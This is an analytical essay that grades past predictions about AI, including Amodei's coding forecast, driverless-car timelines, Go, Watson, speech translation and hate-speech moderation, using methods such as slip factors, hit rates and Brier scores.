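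Amodei judged himself more favorably. Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the 90% forecast "happened, at least at some places", namely Anthropic and many of its customers. That is a narrower claim than the one he made in March 2025. But he was right to complain that some critics had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He described a progression in which AI first writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them, then does 90% and later 100% of engineers' present tasks, and finally reduces demand for engineers by 90%.

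Patel pointed out that compilers, which turn a programmer's text into instructions for the machine, in one sense already write all the lines of software, so a share of lines is a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic's own figures support him. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

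Another reading is more favorable to Amodei. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved his forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that AI might well be generating 90% or more of all new lines of code, since people were using it to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written. That could be true, but it is a guess. On this reading, Amodei could have been right even if human programmers wrote as much as before.

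### Measuring how late a claim was

A verdict of "late" covers both a claim that missed by a month and one that missed by a decade. The slip factor separates them by dividing the time a thing actually took by the time the speaker said it would take. If someone said in January 2010 that a robot would be able to load a dishwasher within five years, and one managed it in January 2020, the slip factor is 10 / 5 = 2. If it had taken four years, the factor would be 0.8.

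A claim that has not yet come true gives only a lower bound on the slip factor. If no robot could load a dishwasher by January 2026, the slip factor is at least 16 / 5 = 3.2, and this bound grows until one can. The elapsed time should be counted only up to the last date for which there is evidence. For Amodei's 90% claim about code everywhere, that is the end of June 2026, almost 16 months after he spoke. Dividing by the six months he allowed gives a slip factor of at least 2.6.

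The result also depends on how the grader treats a range. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that Anthropic would take 9 to 15 months to reach the point where AI wrote 90% of its code. That gives a slip factor of 1.5 to 2.5 if the grader uses the six-month upper limit of Amodei's range, or 2 to 3.3 if the grader uses the middle, which Redwood took as his best guess.

Leaving "not yet" claims out of an average would make forecasters look more punctual than they were, because it would exclude the worst misses. The median can include these claims as long as fewer than half of all claims are unresolved. For example, with slip factors of 0.8, 1, 1.5, at least 2 and at least 3, the median is 1.5 however long the last two claims take.

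The same delay also produces a larger factor for a shorter forecast. A capability predicted within one year that arrives after three has a factor of 3, while one predicted within ten years that arrives after twelve has a factor of 1.2, though both arrived two years late.

### What a hit rate needs beside it

The hit rate is the share of claims judged "on time" among those whose due dates have passed, excluding unclear ones. It means little on its own. If 3 of 10 forecasts that AI would do something came true on time, a person who knew nothing about AI would have been right seven times by answering "not by the due date" to all ten.

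The same test applies to doubters. Someone who always predicts that AI will fail will have exactly the same record as someone who knows nothing, so a high hit rate among doubters is evidence of insight only if they also identified the cases where AI succeeded.

Of the State of AI Report's 69 forecasts, 33 fully came true, so someone who bet against every one would have been right slightly more often, 36 times. But the publishers say they mostly choose unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, and getting 48% of those right would be impressive. To judge whether the record is that good, a reader would need to know how often such events usually happen.

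Small samples add uncertainty to hit rates. By the Wilson formula, 3 hits in 10 claims is compatible with a true hit rate from 11% to 60%. A group with 6 hits in 10 would look twice as accurate, but if two equally accurate groups had nine hits between them, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. With 24 hits in 80 claims, also 30%, the range narrows to between 21% and 41%.

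Even these ranges are too narrow for most collections of AI claims, because the formula treats the claims as independent. Ten executives who all promised driverless cars by 2020 were in effect making the same prediction, so their claims would be right or wrong more or less together.

### Scoring stated probabilities

When a speaker gives a probability, a grader can score how well it matched events. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a thing that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. Here is an invented forecaster with three claims:

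| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software will pass a driving theory test by 2015 | 90% | Happened (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| It will drive a taxi by 2018 | 60% | Did not happen (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| It will win a motor race by 2020 | 20% | Did not happen (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The average is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.14. For comparison, someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. Most of this forecaster's penalty comes from the taxi claim, the only one where he was on the wrong side of 50%.

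A flat "will" amounts to a probability of 100%, so its Brier score is 0 if the claim comes true and 1 if it doesn't. A speaker who makes only flat claims and is right 30% of the time would average 0.70, far worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every question. Scoring a word like "probably" first requires a rule for turning it into a number.

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast events, scored its own forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, using a scale where lower is better. The users' combined forecast scored 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. The company's staff were answering a critic who had called the site's AI forecasts "near chance". They correctly argued that this was unfair, since guessing probabilities at random would score 0.33 on average. Even ideal forecasters score worse on hard questions.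 If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast will average 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The staff also ran a simulation in which every combined forecast was perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened 70% of the time. The score was still worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. So 64 questions are enough to show that forecasters did better than chance, but too few to show how close they came to the best possible score.

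### Two published schemes

The State of AI Report grades its forecasts as hits, partial hits or misses, with a one-line reason for each. A partial hit is a forecast that got the direction right but failed a specific condition. The full list is in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), and some of the grades are generous.

In 2021 the publishers predicted that a small hybrid model would match the best score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They counted this prediction as correct even though the model they credited missed both targets, scoring 89.53% against 90.88% with about a fifth as many parameters. They also counted as correct a prediction that AI agents would surpass people in large game environments, citing two systems that "make progress in this direction".

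Scoring can also be inconsistent. One 2023 forecast, about a billion-dollar training run, was scored as a miss because it had not happened "quite yet". Another from that year, that an AI media company would face an investigation over the American election, was scored as a partial hit with the reason "Not yet, but there's still time."

Regrading the two doubtful hits as misses would lower the hit rate only from 48% to 45%. Giving half credit for partial hits has a larger effect, raising it from 48% to 57%. The effect is larger still for the forecasts made in 2025, where two hits, five partial hits and three misses give a rate of 20% without half credit and 45% with it.

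Three grades also don't distinguish forecasts that came true late from those that never came true. In 2018 the publishers forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the American trade war with China. They marked the forecast a miss a year later, but it had come true by 2022. Under the six verdicts it is "late", with a slip factor of up to about 4.

The AI Forecast Ledger grades other people's claims, so it has less reason to be lenient. It publishes a rule and dated evidence for each verdict. As a check, two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, then judge the claim without seeing the Ledger's verdict. The Ledger marks Amodei's 90% claim as missed, which fits the wide reading of that claim.

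It also marks Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would do better than radiologists within five years as missed. However, it judges that claim by whether AI had displaced radiologists, citing a 17.3% rise in their number in the United States between 2014 and 2023. That evidence is about jobs, but Hinton's claim was about skill and has to be judged on tests of reading scans. Both AI models gave the same verdict, but they were checking the evidence against a rule someone else had written, so their agreement doesn't show that the rule was right.

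## Driverless cars

Some cars now carry passengers with nobody in the front seats, but staff in an office can help the cars when they get stuck. Graders disagree about whether such cars are driverless. In the verdicts below, a car is driverless if nobody is on board to take over, even if remote staff can advise it, because this is roughly what most of the forecasts promised riders.

### A showroom date

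The Pentagon's races of 2005 and 2007 showed that cars could finish a course with nobody inside. General Motors gave its ten-year forecast two months after the second race. According to AP's *GM Envisions Driverless Cars on Horizon* (2008), the company planned to link cars to one another with a cheap computer chip and an antenna, test the technology by 2015 and have driverless cars on the road around 2018. Drivers would hand over control on highways first and keep it on local streets.

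6abc's *GM researching driverless cars* reported that much of the necessary technology already existed, including radar-based cruise control and digital maps. It said the biggest obstacles could be regulation, liability law, privacy and people's love of driving. "Now the question is what does society want to do with it?" said Larry Burns, GM's head of research and development.

Sebastian Thrun, the Stanford scientist who doubted the date, also blamed regulation. His doubt was justified, but regulation was probably not the main reason for the delay. California had a law on driverless cars by September 2012, and the public still waited years to ride in one.

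Nobody was selling a self-driving car in January 2018, and ordinary buyers still can't get one. The closest is Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari, November 2026) reported that Tesla was inviting selected customers to buy one for private use. The car requires a $299 monthly subscription, and it is unclear how it will meet federal safety standards. General Motors' claim is therefore still rated "not yet", with a slip factor of at least 1.9. If Tesla delivers those cars and they work, the verdict will change to "late".

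### Google's five years

In September 2012, Sergey Brin said you could count on one hand the years until people would experience self-driving cars, which implied a deadline of September 2017. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the general public in suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. That was eight years after Brin spoke, so the claim came true late, with a slip factor of 8.0 / 5 = 1.6. The Associated Press reported him as saying the cars would be commercially available within a decade. By that version, his claim came true two years early, if a taxi ride counts as commercial availability.

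A more modest claim from the same period came true. General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, said in autumn 2014 that some of the company's cars would have limited driverless features by 2017. Fortune (2015) gives detecting pedestrians as an example. The company met that deadline, and in 2017 it also began selling a Cadillac that could steer itself on mapped highways while the driver watched the road. Barra was describing equipment already in development for specific models, so her claim was closer to a product schedule than a forecast.

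### Twenty executives and one doubter

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, lists twenty forecasts about driverless cars by executives, from 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025. By his count, none of the eighteen came true on time, and none has come true since.

Brooks doesn't count a service with remote helpers as driverless, so a more lenient grader might mark some of the eighteen predictions "late". With no hits in eighteen, the Wilson formula gives a range of 0% to 18% for the hit rate, which is too narrow because the executives were all predicting much the same thing.

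The claim table leaves out the most quoted promises of those years, including those of Nissan, Ford, Lyft and Tesla's Elon Musk, because it includes only claims traced to a report that gives their wording and date. The table therefore probably makes company leaders look more accurate than a full collection would.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions of his own and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. These are the ones about driverless cars that bear most directly on the taxi services of today:

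| Brooks's prediction of 2018 | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Did not happen earlier |
| Such taxis in 10 major US cities, in cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Did not happen earlier; Waymo reached 10 cities in February 2026, with cars used only as taxis |
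| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area | 2032 | Waymo had something very like it by 2024 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027, but by 2031 | No city has done it |

The first prediction narrowly held. Waymo opened its public service in October 2020, less than three months before the earliest date he allowed, but the service ran in suburbs, not in the centre of a major city.

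### From one suburb to fifteen cities

General Motors did put driverless taxis on the road. Its subsidiary Cruise was the first to run a regular service in the downtown of a major city, San Francisco, that anyone could use with an app. Later, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian for tens of feet. According to Brooks, the company was not entirely open about the accident. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed Cruise in December 2024, almost seventeen years after its forecast.

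Waymo grew from 50,000 paid robotaxi rides a week in May 2024 to half a million in March 2026, according to Oh in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. It passed 100,000 in August 2024 (Mathews, 2024, *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone*) and 250,000 in April 2025.

By the end of October 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as next, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Its fleet had at least 3,800 cars in September, according to a Bloomberg table reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Its largest service areas were about 350 square miles in Phoenix and 330 around San Francisco. In October, the company added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

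Waymo has largely kept its short-term promises. It said it would add two cities in 2025, and opened in Austin and Atlanta. For 2026 it promised Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. All five had opened by the end of February, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, although Waymo's *From the road* (2026) says San Antonio's service was not open to everyone until October. Waymo was already preparing to launch in these cities when it made the claims, so they are weak evidence of how well it can predict five years ahead.

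Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's two chief executives, said in late 2025 that Waymo would be giving a million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Technology Magazine, *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*). She was still outlining a path to that number in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026).

Herger thinks Waymo may already be close, at about four million rides a month. His estimate starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, which can't be right for that summer, because state data that Hubbard reports imply about 1.3 million a month for all of California in July and August.

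A better estimate uses the same fleet table. California had roughly 2,150 of the 3,800 cars and about 357,000 rides a week in September, or 166 rides per car. If cars elsewhere were as busy, Waymo was giving about 630,000 rides a week nationally. Reaching a million by New Year's Eve would take growth of almost 60% in three months, but California's rate grew only 13% from June to September. The deadline hasn't passed, but the claim will probably turn out to be wrong.

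Waymo made the other promise in February, alongside a $16 billion investment, when its service covered six metropolitan areas. Waymo (2026) wrote that it was "laying the groundwork" for service in more than 20 further cities that year, including Tokyo and London. If that was a promise to open in those cities, Waymo needs to serve more than 26 places by the end of the year. At the end of October it served 15, all in the United States. The wording could also mean only that Waymo would prepare to open, a promise it could hardly break.

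### Tesla

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. By October it had reported at least seven accidents. That month Musk announced that the Austin fleet would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. In November he spoke instead of doubling it, which would have made 60 cars. He had also wanted to add six cities by the end of 2025 (Dallas, Houston, Las Vegas, Miami, Phoenix and San Francisco), but according to Brooks the service reached none of them in time.

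Progress was faster in 2026. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) described a fleet that appeared to have no supervisors on board. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) said Tesla had reported 380,000 miles without a monitor in the car by late July and more than a million by 3 September. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Waymo still about 200 million miles ahead.

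In November Kothari listed eight cities in Texas and Florida with Tesla taxis. They include Dallas, Houston and Miami, so three of Musk's six cities have driverless taxis eleven months after his deadline. Tesla also carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a driver supervising each car because of California's rules.

### How Brooks marks himself

Brooks says his 2018 predictions as a whole, including those on robots and space travel, "held up pretty well" but were a little too optimistic. He says this was true of several of his predictions about cars. He had expected sensors to become cheap enough for people to own cars that worked as taxis when their owners weren't using them. Tesla had promoted this idea to its customers, and when it announced a purpose-built taxi instead, Brooks wrote that he "got suckered" by Musk's hype. He says his forecast that a city would ban human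 drivers from a large area by 2031 is in "grave danger".

Rodney Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions are wrong only if the event happens before the date he gives, so a prediction with a distant date can count as accurate even if it was far off. In 2018 he wrote that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. The share was under 8.5% in 2025, and he now calls the forecast "wildly optimistic", but it still counts as accurate. His prediction about driverless taxis in ten cities deserves more credit. Waymo reached ten cities fourteen months after the earliest date he had given, though he had also predicted that private drivers would use the cars part of the time, which Waymo's service does not include.

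His hardest prediction to judge is that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they chose before 2032. In January 2025 he admitted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years sooner than he predicted. He put the prediction in its own category, "hemming and hawing", because everyone had been promised cars that needed no help from people.

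In the summer of 2026, Brooks loosened that test in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. For the fifty-city prediction he now accepts services with remote operators, and he still expects to be right because Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo has since passed the ten cities he assumed for 2026, so it would need to grow only a little more than threefold. If remote helpers are acceptable for fifty cities, they should be acceptable for one city, and then the 2032 prediction has failed. His best remaining defence is that passengers can't choose exactly where the cars stop. He writes that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. That seems a small difference for a forecast that was wrong by eight years, and the table records it as "overtaken".

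Brooks also underestimated Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was not on a path to a real service and that a taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". Riders in Austin could order such a taxi that September.

### Why a service took so much longer than a demonstration

A demonstration has to work once, on a route and a day the organisers choose. If something strange happens on the road every 10,000 miles, a car in a 60-mile race has a 0.6% chance of meeting it. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have met it about 3,300 times.

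Brooks saw one such case outside his own house in November 2025. A delivery truck was stopped on his steep street with a nine-foot load hanging off the back, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past while he walked toward it to make it back up. He thinks a remote worker eventually told the car to turn around.

Some rare events also affect the whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from staff. They got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so stationary cars blocked junctions. The same system had worked during smaller power cuts.

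Proving safety is slow for a different reason. In 2006 and 2007 about 42,000 people a year died on American roads, in about three trillion miles of driving, or 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. If a company's cars were exactly that dangerous, their chance of driving *N* million miles without a death would be e^(−0.014*N*). That chance falls below 5%, the usual standard of evidence, only after about 210 million miles. A company would need to drive that far without a death to show that its cars were no more dangerous than human drivers.

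A hundred test cars driving 40,000 miles a year each would take more than fifty years to do that, while Waymo's California fleet would take about nineteen months at its present mileage. Only a large service can collect enough evidence to show that it is safe, so a company has to start one before that evidence exists. Until then, it can cite data on less serious collisions, which are common enough to count. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, including even the slightest contact. That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published figures in this form.

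The last obstacle is the cost of staff. A driverless taxi still needs people to clean it, charge it, advise it and sometimes go out to close a door that a passenger left open, a job for which Waymo pays gig workers about $20. Brooks wrote that observers believe the cars request help every few miles. The state's figures suggest that requests are much rarer, with 4.9 stops for remote help per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, although cars may also get advice without stopping.

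Empty driving may cost more than the helpers do. That quarter, Waymo drove 47.9% of its California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the same quarter. Not all of that loss is Waymo's, but few companies could sustain a loss that large for long, and General Motors had already decided against doing so.

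On freeways, too, engineers could demonstrate more than a company would risk. General Motors expected driverless cars to operate on freeways first, but Waymo started on city streets and added freeways late. It stopped using them in May 2026 after safety incidents and resumed only at the end of July.

### Claim table

The main tally excludes rows D6, D7 and D10. D6 and D10 repeat a speaker and subject from other rows, and D7 is a prediction for fourteen years ahead, beyond the ten-year limit for near-term claims. The due date for a "no earlier than" claim is the last day on which an early arrival could prove it wrong.

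| No. | Date | Speaker | Outlet | Claim | Due date | Source type | Wording | Stake | Verdict and year achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 7 Jan 2008 | General Motors executives | AP | Self-driving cars could be ready for sale within a decade | 7 Jan 2018 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Not yet (slip factor at least 1.9) |
| D2 | 7 Jan 2008 | Sebastian Thrun, Stanford | AP | Not confident that they will reach showrooms in that time | 7 Jan 2018 | Academic | Hedged | None apparent | On time |
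| D3 | 25 Sept 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Mountain View Voice | People will be able to experience driverless cars within five years | 25 Sept 2017 | Company leader | Flat | Direct | Late, 2020 (slip factor 1.6) |
| D4 | Autumn 2014 | Mary Barra, General Motors | Fortune | Some of its cars will have limited driverless features by 2017 | 31 Dec 2017 | Company leader | Flat | Direct | On time, by 2017 |
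| D5 | 1 Jan 2018 | Rodney Brooks | His blog | Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities, in cars also used with drivers, no earlier than 2025 | 31 Dec 2024 | Commentator | Flat | Reputational | On time |
| D6 | 1 Jan 2018 | Rodney Brooks | His blog | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | 31 Dec 2027 | Commentator | Flat | Reputational | Open |
| D7 | 1 Jan 2018 | Rodney Brooks | His blog | Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area no earlier than 2032 | 31 Dec 2031 | Commentator | Flat | Reputational | Overtaken, 2024 |
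| D8 | By 1 Jan 2025 | Waymo | Brooks's blog | Service in two more US cities in 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | Company leader | Flat | Direct | On time, 2025 |
| D9 | Oct 2025 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Brooks's blog | 500 Tesla taxis in Austin in 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | Company leader | Flat | Direct | Not yet |
| D10 | By 1 Jan 2026 | Waymo | Brooks's blog | Service in five more named US cities in 2026 | 31 Dec 2026 | Company leader | Flat | Direct | On time, 2026 |
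| D11 | Late 2025 | Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo | Technology Magazine | One million trips a week by the end of 2026 | 31 Dec 2026 | Company leader | Flat | Direct | Open |
| D12 | 1 Jan 2026 | Rodney Brooks | His blog | A Tesla taxi with no steering wheel is "years away" (taken as at least two) | 1 Jan 2028 | Commentator | Flat | Reputational | Overtaken, 2026 |

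## Games, speech, translation and image recognition

A claim that a computer will beat a champion at a game is easier to judge than a claim that cars will drive themselves, because a game has a clear result. Speech recognition, translation and image recognition have tests too, but the people newspapers quote rarely say which test they mean.

### Two forecasts about Go

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In 1997, the year IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go.

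Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had helped build Deep Blue, was far more optimistic. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that he believed engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years, using the method that had worked for chess. At the time, the best programs couldn't beat good amateurs. Hsu was organising a student project on the problem at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing and admitted to "more than a small personal stake" in it.

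Deep Blue used brute force, searching 12 turns ahead along every line of play and giving each position it reached a rough score. Its scores were no better than a middling amateur's judgment, but it evaluated 200 million positions a second.

Go is harder for computers than chess. A player has about 200 choices per turn, against about 38 in chess, so the number of possible sequences of moves grows much faster. The final positions are also hard to score, because a program must first work out which stones the opponent can still capture.

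Hsu had an answer to each problem. His answer to the first was pruning, or skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Standard pruning cuts the effective number of choices per move to about its square root, and a newer technique cuts it to about its fourth root. The newer technique would reduce Go's 200 choices to about 3.8, while standard pruning reduces chess's 38 to about 6.2, so a well-pruned Go search would grow no faster than Deep Blue's chess search had.

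For the second, he estimated that settling which stones were safe would require examining between a thousand and a million extra positions for every final position. The machine might therefore have to be a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He thought a single modern chip could be 100 times as fast, combining 480 such chips would provide another factor of 100, and ten years of progress in chips would provide the last factor of 100.

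David Levy, the chess master who won a bet against computers in 1978, predicted for years that they would not master Go until about 2035. He recalled this in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, written a month before the match that proved him wrong. Strong Go players often can't explain why one move is better than another, and he didn't see how programmers could write that knowledge into a program. He had earlier predicted, correctly, that a program would beat the world chess champion in 1997.

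AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. That was 8.4 years after Hsu's article and 19 years before Levy's date.

Neither man foresaw how it would happen. The first change in method was Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays out thousands of partly random games from a position and favours the moves that win most often. This let programs score a position without knowledge of strategy. In 2009 Fuego, a program using this method, had a top professional in serious trouble on a small board. *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, an IEEE Spectrum article by Fuego's developers, reports that the program "knew nothing about the game beyond the basic rules".

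The second change was to add neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Engineers had been using them to recognise pictures, and a Go position can be treated as a picture. AlphaGo's networks learned to identify promising moves and estimate who was ahead, using expert games and games AlphaGo played against itself. The tree search then concentrated on the promising moves.

Hsu was right that search would matter but wrong that speed could replace judgement. Levy was right that nobody would write down what experts know, but the program didn't need that because it learned from the experts' games.

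The table records Hsu's claim as "on time" because a capability claim is about what a machine can do. But Hsu also said which method would work, and a grader who treats the method as a condition would have to mark the claim "not yet". The table records Levy's claim as "overtaken".

### What nobody outside the company knew

AlphaGo beat a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, by five games to nil in a closed-door match in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. Google announced the result only on 27 January 2016, in *AlphaGo*. Between those dates, Facebook (2015) wrote that the best humans were still better than the best programs. That may still have been true, but nobody outside DeepMind could have checked. Experts had expected a win over a professional to take another decade, according to Youkyung Lee's Associated Press report *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*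 (2016), but the October match had already proved that forecast wrong.

After seeing the October games, Lee Sedol predicted on 22 February 2016 that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He thought AlphaGo had played slightly below his level and hadn't had enough time to improve, but he was less sure about a match a year or two later. The day before the first game, he told reporters that he might lose one game (Yoon, 2016, *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m*). AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

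### A quiz show in 2010

In April 2009 IBM announced that its question-answering program, Watson, would compete on *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz full of puns and indirect clues. A spokesman hoped for a final match in 2010, according to Scientific American's *IBM readies supercomputer to face off against Jeopardy! contestants*. But Watson's developers told Markoff (2009), in *Computer Program to Take On ‘Jeopardy!’*, that they weren't yet confident it could compete successfully with human champions, who typically get 85% of their responses right.

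IBM taped Watson's *Jeopardy!* match in January 2011, a few weeks after its deadline. Markoff (2011) reported in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* that Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. The claim is "late", with a slip factor barely above 1. IBM had said only when the match would happen, so the verdict would have been the same if Watson had lost.

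Watson's Jeopardy! score probably overstates how much better it was than its human opponents at answering questions. When it was confident, it could press the buzzer within 10 milliseconds, and it buzzed first on 24 of the 30 clues in one round.

### Talking to computers

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had been forecasting since the 1990s that people would talk to their computers. Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) says his earliest predictions were that speech would surpass keyboards within a decade. But in the October 1997 remark it quotes, Gates predicted only that speech would join the keyboard and mouse.

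In *College Tour*, a speech at Carnegie Mellon University on 21 February 2008, Gates (2008) said that in five years people would do more searches by speech than by keyboard. The Associated Press report, which CBS News carried as *Microsoft Says Goodbye To Keyboards*, included both the prediction and its five-year date. In the same speech, Gates joked that computer scientists had missed the date for good speech recognition by only "a couple of decades or so".

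Nobody seems to have published a count of spoken and typed searches for February 2013. But in 2014 Andrew Ng forecast that speech and images together would make up half of searches in five years, which makes sense only if speech alone was still below half. The verdict is therefore "not yet", with a slip factor of at least 1.2.

Franz Och, Google's head of translation, chose a vaguer target. He told The Times in February 2010 that within a few years software should be able to translate spoken conversation "reasonably well", a remark that The Independent's *A phone that translates 6,000 languages in real time, really?* repeats. Other outlets soon improved on it:

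| Version | What it promised | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| Och's words to The Times | Translation that works reasonably well in "a few years" | February 2015 |
| Maclean's' *Google takes on the language barrier* | A translating phone on sale within a couple of years | 2012 |
| Och to the Los Angeles Times, March 2010 | Something "people find useful" a few years down the road | March 2015 |
| Och to Sarno (2010) | Live interpreting of phone calls in the "not-too-distant future" | None |

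Google had to explain that it wasn't about to launch such a phone, Silicon UK reported. The Daily Mail had told its readers not to bother learning foreign languages.

By early 2015 Google's translation app could interpret a spoken conversation between some pairs of languages, so a working product arrived in time. The verdict is "unclear" because whether it worked "reasonably well" depends on the conversation, and Och named no test. If he had meant as well as a person, he would probably have been wrong. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which AI researchers did not expect machines to overtake human translators until 2024.

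### Machines that see and hear

In mid-2015 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, hoped to deliver within ten years computers that could tell a blind person what was in a picture, according to Computing's *Facebook CEO Zuckerberg touts artificial intelligence and virtual reality*. Sohail noted in *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks That AI Will Start Outperforming Humans* that Facebook released a feature that did this, using object recognition, in April 2016. Recognising objects is a limited form of description, but by 2023 chatbots could describe a photograph in full sentences, so the claim came true on time by either standard.

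Mark Zuckerberg narrowed his sweeping claim when he repeated it. In November 2015 he said that a goal for the next five to ten years was to beat people at "vision, hearing, language, general cognition", according to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you* (2015). By April 2016 he had dropped general cognition, telling investors he thought it possible that computers would be better than people at seeing, hearing and language in five to ten years (BigDATAwire, 2016). CIO's *Zuckerberg sees 'better than human' AI in next 10 years* adds his caveat that this didn't mean computers would be thinking.

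The table uses the April version because it is a forecast rather than a goal. It was due in April 2026 and is hard to grade. On the image-recognition test ImageNet, programs were already making fewer errors than a trained person in early 2015, so on that test the claim about vision was true before he made it. But seeing also includes judging distances, following a crowded scene and noticing what is odd about it, and no single test covers all of that, so the verdict is "unclear".

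### Who measures hate speech?

On 10 April 2018 Zuckerberg told the US Senate he was optimistic that in five to ten years Facebook would have AI tools able to handle "some of the nuances" of hate speech and flag it more accurately. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg* also includes removing hate speech, which he didn't mention in that sentence. Predictions that give a range of years are judged at the end of the range, so this one stays open until April 2028. Whether it is on course depends on whose figures one uses.

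In October 2021 Facebook said that AI found more than 97% of the hateful content it removed, and that the amount of hate speech users saw had fallen by almost half in three quarters, as Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reported. Hours earlier a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted as Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, had reported a senior Facebook engineer's 2019 estimate that automated systems removed posts that accounted for just 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. Another team estimated the share at 3% to 5% in March 2021.

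Both sets of figures can be right because they are shares of different totals. Suppose users see 1,000 hateful posts, all equally often. Software removes 39 of them, and staff remove one more after a complaint. Software then accounts for 39 of 40 removals, or 97.5%, but has caught only 3.9% of the hate speech.

The first figure can also rise while the software stays the same. If staff had acted on 20 complaints, software would have accounted for 39 of 59 removals, or 66%. According to the Journal's documents, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its AI look more successful in public statistics.

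A policy change in 2025 made the figures even harder to interpret. Meta, formerly Facebook, stopped searching proactively for all but the most serious violations and removed far fewer hateful posts, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported. Hateful comments aimed at American lawmakers then rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. These figures reflect what Meta chose to look for, so they are weak evidence of what its software could find.

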